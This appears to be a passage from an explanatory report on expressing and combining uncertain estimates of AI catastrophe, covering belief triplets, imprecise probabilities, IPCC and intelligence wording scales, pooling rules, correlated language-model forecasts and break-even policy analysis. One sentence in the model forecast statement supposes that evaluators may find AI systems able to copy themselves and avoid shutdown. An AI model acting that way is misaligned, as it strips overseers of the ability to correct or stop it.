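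Lohn writes this as a triplet, [C, N, I], for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to one, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as

p = C/(C + N)

For the die, this gives 1/3.

Belief differs from ordinary probability, in which an 80% chance that somebody is guilty means a 20% chance that they are innocent. Lohn imagines a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports an 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness tells you nothing either way.

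The concerned group in the structured debate began with a median of 25%, which could stand for very different triplets.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Someone with the first triplet thinks they know everything relevant and the rest is chance. Someone with the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn suggests that a person who says 25% might even mean the third, that there is some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. In that case they would be using "probability" for what Lohn calls Belief.

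The sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. A triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that they also differed in Belief.

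Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn acknowledges that putting numbers on Belief and Plausibility is as hard as estimating a probability, and that experts have had less practice at it. The several rules for combining people's triplets can also give different and sometimes paradoxical answers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, nonetheless thinks Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

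The formula for p also implicitly assumes that the hidden faces have stars as often as the faces you have seen, because it ignores the hidden ones. If you gave each hidden face a 50% chance of having a star instead, the probability would be 5/12, or 42%. The same assumption would change the second triplet's probability from 25% to 49.9%. So to get a probability from a triplet, you also have to decide what to assume about the things you don't know.

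A Bayesian, who represents beliefs with probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives, could object that the triplet isn't needed. A narrow distribution and a wide one can both average 25%, just as the two engineers' distributions both averaged 5%. Lohn replies that distributions are familiar but impose a shape that people can rarely justify. That is true, but 0.001 and 0.003 are also hard to justify. Lohn's two extra questions seem more useful than the arithmetic, since experts can answer them in words.

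### Sets of probabilities

Instead of choosing a single probability, a forecaster could also report every value from 3% to 8% without preferring any of them. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Here, the members all agree that the catastrophe is less likely than rolling a six with a fair die, but they disagree about whether it is more likely than 5%.

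One argument for imprecise probabilities is that you can't tell from a single number whether it is based on strong evidence or none. If about half of a coin's last hundred tosses were heads, you would give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. You might also say 50% for a coin you have never seen tossed, which could be biased either way. With imprecise probabilities, the first answer would still be 50%, but the second could be the whole range from 0% to 100%.

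Sometimes there isn't even an obvious number to start from. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? It is hard to see why a reasonable person would have to say 36% rather than 47%.

Defenders of precise probabilities reply that a single number doesn't have to contain everything a person believes. Someone who has seen a coin tossed a hundred times will hardly change their estimate after one more toss, but someone who has seen no tosses will change it a lot. Similarly, Beta(1, 19) and Beta(50, 950) both have a mean of 5%, but new evidence shifts the first much more. This reply explains how the two people learn, but it doesn't justify the common preference for betting on the familiar coin.

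Imprecise probabilities can also make learning impossible. If the committee's opinions cover everything from 0% to 100%, they will usually still do so after new evidence, because the members who started near the extremes will stay near them. This problem is called belief inertia. One answer is that nobody should start with a range that wide, because evidence can shift a narrower one. If evidence doubled the odds of catastrophe, a range of 3% to 8% would become about 6% to 15%.

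Evidence can also make a precise probability imprecise. Suppose someone knows whether a claim is true, but you know nothing about it. They write "true" on one side of a fair coin and "false" on the other, putting the correct answer on the heads side and hiding which side that is. They toss the coin, and it lands with "true" facing up. Before the toss, every committee member gave heads a 50% chance. Now the members who are sure the claim is true are sure the coin landed heads, and those who are sure it is false are sure it landed tails. The committee's range has widened from exactly 50% to 0–100%, and it would have done so if "false" had landed facing up too. Philosophers call this dilation. Critics find it absurd, while defenders say it correctly reflects how little you know about the claim.

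Elga's main objection concerns two bets on a coin whose bias you don't know. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. If your probability of heads is the whole range from 0% to 100%, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$10 to $15, so you could reasonably refuse both. But accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga later acknowledged that some decision rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, though those rules have odd results in other cases.

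A forecaster who reports a set of probabilities for AI catastrophe doesn't have to pretend that 5% is better supported than 4%. But they still have to choose where the set starts and ends, and a lower limit of 3% is no easier to defend than a best guess of 5%.

### Likelihood and confidence in official reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, separates how likely something is from how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for each. Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability, while confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

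US intelligence agencies also separate likelihood from confidence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives seven likelihood terms, each with its own probability range. The table shows the term for each of four probabilities on each organisation's main scale.

| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Exceptionally unlikely | No term, because the scale starts at 1% |
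| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 5% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance or very unlikely |
| 20% | Unlikely | Very unlikely or unlikely |

Neither scale works well for AI catastrophe. The concerned group in the structured debate finished with a 20% estimate for existential catastrophe, which the IPCC would call "unlikely". That label is accurate, but many people would find it oddly mild for a one-in-five chance of losing civilisation.

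Under the IPCC guidance, authors should also normally give a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. When scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it, authors should leave out the confidence level too and say only whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

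Under these rules, a report on AI catastrophe would probably say "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no number. That would avoid false precision, but readers couldn't tell whether the authors thought the risk was closer to 5% or one in a million. Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to describe unlikely outcomes that would do great harm, which are hard to compare without a number.

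The intelligence standards forbid analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. But in a 2019 paper released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, found that agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant. They all emphasised the quality of sources, but some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made or how hard the question was. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. The paper suggests that the agencies consider replacing confidence levels.

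Likelihood and confidence aren't fully separate. The paper gives the example of an analyst who says that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but has "low confidence" in that judgment, which makes no sense. A low probability, though, can make sense even with almost no evidence. If a stranger claims that your house will burn down tomorrow and gives no reason, you can sensibly think it very unlikely.

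Readers often misunderstand likelihood terms even when no confidence level is attached. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. People typically took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they would tend to overestimate a risk described as "very unlikely".

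Even IPCC authors don't use the terms consistently. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked them to give probability ranges for phrases such as "very unlikely" with "high confidence". Only 42% of the ranges for that phrase fell within the official one of 0% to 10%. When "very unlikely" was paired with "medium confidence" instead, only 20% did, and both ends of the ranges moved towards 50%.

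This could be a serious problem for a small probability. If a forecaster says AI catastrophe is very unlikely but adds that they have low confidence in the estimate, readers may move the probability towards 50%, as Ed did with the Yellowstone eruption.

Budescu (2016) recommends printing the numbers beside the words and using a narrower range when the data support one, such as "likely (65%–75%)". For AI catastrophe, giving the number first and describing the evidence in a separate sentence, without grading it "low" or "moderate", would be better still. Readers learn more from a sentence saying that there are no past cases than from a grade, and they are less likely to mistake it for a probability.

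### A model statement

The forecaster with the 5% estimate could write:

> There is about a 5% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period by 2100. This includes accidents, deliberate misuse and loss of human control, and it allows for governments and companies responding to warnings. The chance is about 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and about 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The 5% assumes a 40% chance of the second case. Changing that assumption to anywhere from 10% to 70% gives estimates between 3% and 8%, but a reasonable estimate could be outside this range because it tests only one assumption. The evidence is weak because it consists mainly of experts' judgments and there are no past cases to count. Forecasters also disagree. In 2022, the median estimate was 2.1% among superforecasters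 and 12% among AI experts. There is a 20% chance that evaluators will report by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. That would raise the estimate to about 9%. Otherwise, it will fall to about 4%.

The first sentence contains the outcome, the date and the probability, because it may be the only one people quote. The second explains which causes count and what the estimate assumes about people's response.

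The 2% and 10% come from the 2026 panel, but the 40%, 20%, 9% and 4% are the forecaster's own judgments, made up here for illustration. A critic who thinks rapid progress has a 60% chance can calculate that the estimate should be 6.8%. The critic might also object that the forecaster treats any progress short of rapid as slow, which probably makes the 5% too low.

When the forecaster revises the estimate, they should explain why. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a rise from 5% to 9% reflects new evidence about AI or only a switch to a different panel's figures. ODNI's standards require intelligence analysts to explain changes in their major judgments.

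## How to combine estimates that disagree

In the structured debate, the sceptics began with a median of 0.1% and the concerned group with a median of 25%. Pooling these estimates means combining them into one probability by a stated rule. The table applies four such rules to the two medians, which are 1/999 and 1/3 in odds.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1% + 25%)/2 | 12.6% |
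| Geometric mean of odds | Odds of √(1/999 × 1/3) | 1.8% |
| Multiplying the odds | Odds of 1/999 × 1/3 | 0.03% |
| Yager's rule | Multiply, but count conflict as ignorance | Belief 0.025%, Plausibility 25% |

The highest of the three probabilities is about 376 times the lowest, while the original estimates differed by a factor of 250. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the disagreement between the estimates.

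### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is right if one group's estimate is correct and you can't tell which. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 25%, your probability should be 12.6%, for the same reason that the house with good or bad wiring had a 25% chance of fire. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the arithmetic mean is otherwise a fair compromise between people and not a good summary of their evidence. The mean also barely changes when a very low estimate gets even lower. If the sceptics had said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, it would have fallen only to 12.5%.

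Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging the log-odds, so low estimates count for much more than in a simple average of the probabilities. A sceptical estimate of one in a billion would lower the combined estimate from 1.8% to about 0.002%. Dietrich and List recommend this method for people who have the same information but interpret it differently.

That describes the debate fairly well, because both groups read the same material and discussed it for eight weeks. But they also started from different reference classes, and if you think one of those is the right one, the arithmetic mean is better. A reasonable person could therefore defend either 1.8% or 12.6%.

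One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it is externally Bayesian, which means that updating each estimate on new evidence and then pooling them gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. Suppose both groups learn something that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics should move to 0.4% and the concerned group to 57%.

| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
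|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Dietrich and List point out that the arithmetic mean allows manipulation, even by people with good intentions. Someone who wanted a more alarming figure could withhold evidence until the estimates had been pooled.

The geometric mean has a different flaw. When an estimate covers both extinction and disempowerment, the result can depend on whether the two are pooled together or separately. Suppose one expert gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 20%, and another gives extinction 20% and disempowerment 1%. Both put the total at 21%, so pooling their totals gives 21%. Pooling the three outcomes separately (extinction, disempowerment and neither) and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives a total of 10%. The arithmetic mean gives 21% both ways.

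*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula avoids both problems except adopting one expert's estimates. It also cites statisticians who think this matters less than it seems, because a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

### Multiplying independent evidence

Multiplying the odds makes sense when each person has separate evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each have private information and all put the chance of some event at 90%. The panel as a whole has more evidence than any member, so its probability should be above 90%. For two people, the formula is

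p = p₁p₂/[p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) give an example in which you think something has a 40% chance and a newspaper columnist says 80%. Averaging the two gives 60%, while multiplying the odds gives about 73%. They favour multiplying because the result then doesn't depend on the order in which you read several columnists.

The formula assumes that everyone started from 50% before seeing any evidence. Both 0.1% and 25% are below 50%, so it treats even the concerned group's 25% as evidence against a catastrophe, which that group would not expect, and the result is lower than either estimate. If both groups started from some other probability, you have to divide the product by the odds of that starting point.

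| Shared starting point | Result of multiplying |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 25% |

In the last row, the sceptics' estimate equals the starting point, so it counts as adding no evidence and the pooled result is the concerned group's estimate. Pooling by multiplication therefore requires an anchor, just as shrinkage does. The method is also a poor choice for this pair because the two groups had largely the same evidence.

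Lohn describes two related rules for combining estimates from people who may be partly ignorant. If neither group admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.001, 0.999, 0] and [0.25, 0.75, 0]. Multiplying the matching numbers gives 0.00025 for catastrophe and 0.74925 for no catastrophe. The remaining 0.2505 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each group's number for catastrophe by the other's number for no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which again gives 0.03% for catastrophe. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves almost no evidence for a catastrophe (a Belief of 0.025%) but doesn't rule one out (a Plausibility of 25%).

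Lohn also suggests discounting experts who may be unreliable. If you treat each group as 30% reliable and assign the other 70% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 5.4%. Lohn's formula for converting a triplet into a probability then gives 10.8%, more than 300 times the earlier figure. The sceptics' near-certainty no longer dominates the result, but the 30% is a guess.

### Medians in large groups

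The median of two estimates is the same as their arithmetic mean, but in a large group the median and mean can be far apart. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The first row of the table shows five invented estimates whose mean and median are equal. In the other rows, one person changes their answer.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
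|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 65% | 16.2% | 5% | 3.9% |
| The 65% becomes 95% | 22.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| The 0.1% becomes one in a million | 16.2% | 5% | 1.0% |

The mean is sensitive to very high answers. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low ones, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero, so it can't be used for a survey like this unless someone first removes or changes the zeros. The median depends only on the middle answer, so a few careless answers can't move it much.

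The median also doesn't reflect real concern among a minority. If 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0.1%. The mean is about 25%, which seems a better summary when almost half the group thinks a disaster is as likely as not.

The evidence on which method is most accurate comes from ordinary forecasting questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that medians generally beat means in a forecasting tournament. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* cites two large comparisons in which the geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the mean, and recommends it as the default. It recommends the median when there are badly calibrated outliers, and the arithmetic mean when the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

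### Extremizing and shrinkage

Averaging estimates can give a result that is too close to 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a coin of unknown bias. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss. The right pooled answer is 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 3/4 if they saw different tosses, because the coin has then landed heads twice. Any average of their estimates is 2/3, so in the second case forecasters need to move it further from 50%, which they call extremizing.

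A common method is to multiply the pooled log-odds by a number greater than 1. Multiplying by 1.5 would lower the 1.8% to 0.25%. With two forecasters, doubling the pooled log-odds is the same as multiplying their odds, which gives 0.03% again.

Pushing a combined forecast away from 50% can be a mistake when the event is rare. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for pushing it away from the base rate instead. Suppose two forecasters in Phoenix, where it rains on 10% of days, have independent evidence and both give rain a 30% chance. Both have seen signs of rain, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%, at about 62%. A rule that pushes away from 50% would put it below 30%.

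Extremizing can also be wrong when forecasters share information. In an example from the same paper, two experts each look at two loans to judge whether another borrower will default. One sees two defaults and says 75%, while the other sees one default and says 50%, so their average is 62.5%. If the four loans were all different, three of them defaulted and Laplace's rule gives 4/6, or 67%, which is further from 50% than the average. But if both experts saw the same defaulted loan, there were only three loans and two defaults. The rule then gives 3/5, or 60%, so the average should move towards 50% instead.

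Extremizing and shrinkage use the same log-odds formula, which multiplies the gap between the anchor and the estimate by b. For shrinkage b is below 1, and for extremizing it is above 1. The table shows both applied to the pooled estimate of 1.8%, with b = 0.46 from the earnings forecasts for shrinkage and an illustrative b = 1.5 for extremizing.

| Anchor | Shrinking (b = 0.46) | Extremizing (b = 1.5) |
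|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 14% | 0.25% |

The two adjustments correct for different faults. An average is underconfident when people have different evidence, and overconfident when their forecasts are all too extreme. A group can have both faults, and the right value of b depends on which is larger.

At long horizons, the limited evidence favours shrinking the average forecast or leaving it alone. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that extremizing a pooled forecast of a quantity such as a growth rate moves it away from the quantity's usual average. Extremizing analysts' growth forecasts for the top fifth of companies would have raised them above 22.4%, when actual growth was 9.5%. Halperin and Mazlish also found that averages of economists' forecasts were too extreme, especially six to ten years ahead.

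Tetlock and colleagues compared simple averaging with a more complex method designed for forecasters who have different information. The complex method was more accurate at five and ten years, but simple averaging was slightly better at 25 years. They suggest that forecasters had useful specialist knowledge about the next decade, but that their disagreements about the next 25 years were mostly noise. Both the difference and the sample were small.

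How much to extremize also depends on how much information the forecasters have already shared. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because the members have already pooled what they know. The structured debate also suggests little need for extremizing, because the two groups' estimates barely moved over eight weeks of sharing evidence. The estimates should have changed a good deal if each group had held important evidence that the other lacked.

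To settle the question, researchers would need several hundred pooled probabilities from ten or more years ago, all with known outcomes. They could then calculate which value of b would have made the forecasts most accurate. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends extremizing only when a group's past forecasts have proved underconfident. Tetlock's 25-year data include 82 outcomes on two subjects, with answers in steps of 10%. That is too little data to find the right b for a small probability.

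### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging estimates reduces random error but not a bias the forecasters share. If three forecasters give 18%, 20% and 22% for an event with a 10% chance, their average is 20%, and asking a thousand more people with the same bias wouldn't improve it.

Errors can also be partly shared, so that people tend to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. If the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the average of N people is about as accurate as the average of

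N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people are worth about five, and a million are still worth about five. The formula leaves out any bias that is the same on every question, which averaging doesn't reduce at all.

The earnings forecasts that failed were consensus figures. Combining analysts' estimates should have removed much of the noise in each one, but the forecasts for the top fifth were still 12.9 percentage points too high. Analysts read the same company reports and attend the same briefings, and many of their employers have the same reasons to be optimistic.

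AI researchers also read many of the same papers and arguments. A survey of 1,321 of them can measure their average opinion fairly precisely, but it can't show how far that opinion is from the truth. Wide disagreement doesn't guarantee that their errors will cancel, either. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that a crowd benefits when its members' errors are weakly correlated, which is different from their estimates being widely spread.

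### What 241 language models agreed on

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that AI researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

The models' answers had a mean of 10.2% and a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. If the models were independent forecasters, the standard error of the mean would be 4.6/√241, or about 0.3 points. Taken at face value, that would put the risk almost certainly between 9.6% and 10.8%.

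But the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the researcher survey and articles about it. The models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar in 18% of cases. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the companies' efforts to align their models. Treating them as 241 new opinions would count the same human opinions again.

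Studies of questions with known answers show how little a crowd of models can add:

- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The 0.77 may exaggerate how alike the models are, since a surprising outcome counts against every forecaster at once.
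- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model had almost unrelated random errors, which averaging could remove. But different models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less affected by extreme cases.
- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculated that five models' judgments were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

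Nobody knows the correlation for questions about AI catastrophe. If it were 0.5, Kauk's 241 models would be worth about two independent forecasters.

The models' estimates are also becoming more alike. Their standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points among later ones. The later models may agree more because they are closer to the truth or because they share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors.

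More expensive models gave higher probabilities, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests this could reflect some real understanding of what AI systems can do, since expensive models tend to be more capable. The expensive models might equally have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. Kauk proposes training a model without the published estimates and asking it the same question, which would test between these explanations much better than asking another 241 models.

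Language models could also make human estimates more alike if enough people consult them before answering. Spiro looked for this in Metaculus forecasts made before and after the release of ChatGPT and found no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

### Weighting forecasters by track record

A pooled estimate can give more weight to people who have forecast well. This weighting can change the result for the original pair even more than the choice of average does.

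| Weight on the sceptics | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 0.18% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 16% |

Weighting forecasts works well when there are enough past results to set the weights. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined language models' forecasts using weights based on their earlier answers. In 11 of 16 comparisons, it found a pair of weaker models that together matched or beat the strongest single model. Adding more models didn't consistently help. Each comparison covered more than 1,000 questions, but only 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers by mid-2025, and participants' accuracy on those was unrelated to how likely they thought catastrophe was.

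Giving more weight to better forecasters may not help with estimates about the distant future, even when the difference in skill is real. Tetlock's nuclear experts had better records than the other forecasters, but both groups gave almost the same probability of nuclear war within a century, so weighting the experts more heavily would barely change the combined estimate. Tetlock and colleagues leave open how much short-range accuracy should count towards 50- and 100-year forecasts. They write that Bayesians would be surprised if it counted for nothing, and that sceptics of long-range forecasting would be surprised if it counted for much more.

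Track records on rare disasters also favour whoever gives the lowest probabilities, until a disaster happens. On the question of nuclear war, the experts' average Brier score was 0.01 and the other forecasters' was 0.06 (lower is better). If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the scores would have been 0.85 and 0.73. Weights based on scores from before that war would have favoured the experts, whose forecasts would have turned out to be worse.

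It would be more sensible to weight people by their records on related questions, such as how fast AI will improve, and to use those weights only for that part of the estimate. Dietrich and List show that with weighted arithmetic means, a person generally needs the same weight for every outcome. Otherwise the pooled probabilities may not add up to 1, for example if a group gives more weight to AI specialists on the chance of extinction and to superforecasters on the chance of survival. The group could, however, use different weights to pool the probability of rapid progress and the probability of catastrophe if progress is rapid, then multiply the two results.

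Without a relevant record, equal weights are easier to defend than weights chosen by someone who already has an opinion about the answer.

### When to publish the clusters separately

A single pooled number is most useful when people's estimates form one group and differ mainly because of noise. If five forecasters say 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%, a report that gives only their median loses little information. But if a group is split between 0.1% and 25%, the pooled figure could be 12.6% or 1.8%, depending on the method, and everyone in the group may believe neither. Dietrich and List distinguish between a consensus, which everyone adopts as their own opinion, and a compromise, which people use only when acting as a group. Any pooled figure from the structured debate would be a compromise.

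The pooled figure would also depend on whom the organisers invited. The debate had 11 people on each side. If there had been 15 sceptics and 7 concerned participants, each giving their group's original median, the arithmetic mean would have been 8% and the median 0.1%. With the numbers reversed, the mean would have been 17% and the median 25%. Publishing the two clusters separately prevents the ratio of sceptics to concerned participants from determining the reported probability.

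Reporting clusters separately also makes changes easier to interpret. If a pooled estimate rises from 5% to 8% between two surveys, respondents may have become more worried, or the second survey may have included a larger share of worried people. Readers can tell which happened if the report gives each cluster's size and median.

*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasts alongside the pooled figure. This works well for a single spread-out group, but it can hide a gap in the middle of the distribution. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) includes imprecise probabilities among the alternatives, so a divided group could report a set of values instead of one. For the debate, the whole range from 0.1% to 25% would include many values that neither group's median supports, so reporting the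 two medians would represent people's views better.

Each cluster of estimates is most informative when reported with the reasoning behind it. A report on the debate could say that 11 sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and finished with a median estimate of 0.12%, while 11 concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans and finished with a median of 20%. It should add that the organisers chose people who disagreed. Anyone who needs a single number can pool the medians, provided they say which rule they used and show what the other rules would give.

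## How to act on an imprecise probability

A government deciding whether to require an AI safety measure doesn't need to know the exact probability of catastrophe. It needs to know whether the probability is above the break-even point, where the measure's expected benefit equals its cost:

break-even probability = cost/(loss × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The measure breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 1%, since 1% × 0.1 × $1 trillion is $1 billion. It prevents an expected loss of $3 billion if the probability is 3%, but only $300 million if it is 0.3%.

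### Who should support a measure

The table shows which groups should support a measure at different costs, given their median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. As before, the loss is 1,000 and the measure removes a tenth of the risk. The estimates from the two groups in the structured debate also include unrecoverable collapse.

| Cost | Break-even | Debate sceptics (0.12%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) | Debate's concerned group (20%) |
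|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | No | No | No | Yes |
| 30 | 30% | No | No | No | No |

All four groups should support the measure if it costs less than 0.12, and none should if it costs more than 20. Their disagreement matters only for costs in between, though that range is wide. Members of the same group would also disagree with each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that a quarter of the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 1% or more, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 0.25% or less.

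The size of the loss can matter as much as the probability. The superforecasters' median probability for the tournament's milder outcome, in which AI kills more than 10% of people, was 2.1%, and the experts' was 12%. If that outcome counts as a loss of 1,000, both groups should support a measure that costs 1. Extinction could kill ten times as many people, so it might count as a loss of 10,000. The break-even probability for extinction would then be 0.1%, and the estimates of all four groups in the table would be above it.

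The share of the risk removed is usually a guess too. If the measure removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even would rise from 1% to 10%. The break-even also depends on how long people have to keep paying. A measure that costs 1 every year until 2100 costs about 74 in total, which raises the break-even from 1% to 74%.

The probability in the formula has to be the probability of catastrophe if the measure isn't adopted. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) generally assumes that estimates describe "business as usual", with people working to reduce the risk about as much as they do now. If a forecaster says 0.5% because they expect governments to adopt the measure, that number can't show that the measure is unnecessary.

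### When a ranking or a placeholder is enough

*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) describes three uses for a probability of catastrophe, which need different degrees of accuracy.

Probabilities need to be most precise when they are used for prediction. An insurer setting a premium, or a government comparing costs with expected benefits, needs a number that is roughly right. For setting priorities, it can be enough to know which of two catastrophes is more likely. Coordination requires the least precision, because people only have to agree on a placeholder or a limit. If sceptics and worried people both accept that the risk is at least 0.1%, they can support the cheapest measure in the table without resolving their other disagreements.

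Estimates made for one purpose are often used for another. Beard and colleagues mention two well-known estimates of the chance of human extinction. Rees's was part of a scientists' warning, and Stern's helped to set a discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. Neither purpose required working out how much to spend on preventing a particular catastrophe. Beard and colleagues stress again in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), a reply to the risk researcher Seth Baum, that the right kind of claim depends on the context.

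A government also needs to know what a measure would achieve, which a survey of overall probabilities can't show. Beard and colleagues see more promise in fault trees, diagrams of how smaller failures could combine into a large one, because they show how changing one part affects the whole. Carlsmith's chain has the same advantage. If a measure halved the probability of one of his six steps and didn't change the others, it would halve the risk from that route, whatever the other five probabilities were. So a chain can help estimate what share of the risk a measure would remove, even when the chain's final probability is unreliable.

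### Expected value and the worst plausible case

When the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, people need a rule for choosing. The table compares two hypothetical measures, again for a loss of 1,000. Mandatory testing costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk, while strict limits on AI development cost 30 and remove half of it. The last three columns give the expected benefit minus the cost.

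| Measure | If the risk is 0.12% | If it is 3% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandatory testing | −0.9 | 2 | 19 |
| Strict limits | −29.4 | −15 | 70 |

Strict limits cost 29 more than testing and remove another 40% of the risk, so they are the better choice only if the probability of catastrophe is above 29/400, or 7.25%.

To maximise expected value, a government picks one best guess of the probability and chooses the measure with the highest net benefit at that probability. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.12% or 20%, the best guess is the arithmetic mean, about 10%. Strict limits would then have a net benefit of 20, and testing 9. But someone who pooled the two estimates by the geometric mean of odds would get 1.7%, where testing has a net benefit of 0.7 and the limits have a net loss of 21.5. The main objection to this rule is that the choice of a very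 expensive policy can depend on how somebody averaged two weak guesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a large enough loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived. If that makes the loss a billion instead of 1,000, the break-even probability for testing falls to one in 100 million, and almost any precaution is worth taking. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

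Leaving out future generations avoids this problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic action. So for a risk that size, their objection is to the 1% estimate rather than to multiplying it by the stakes.

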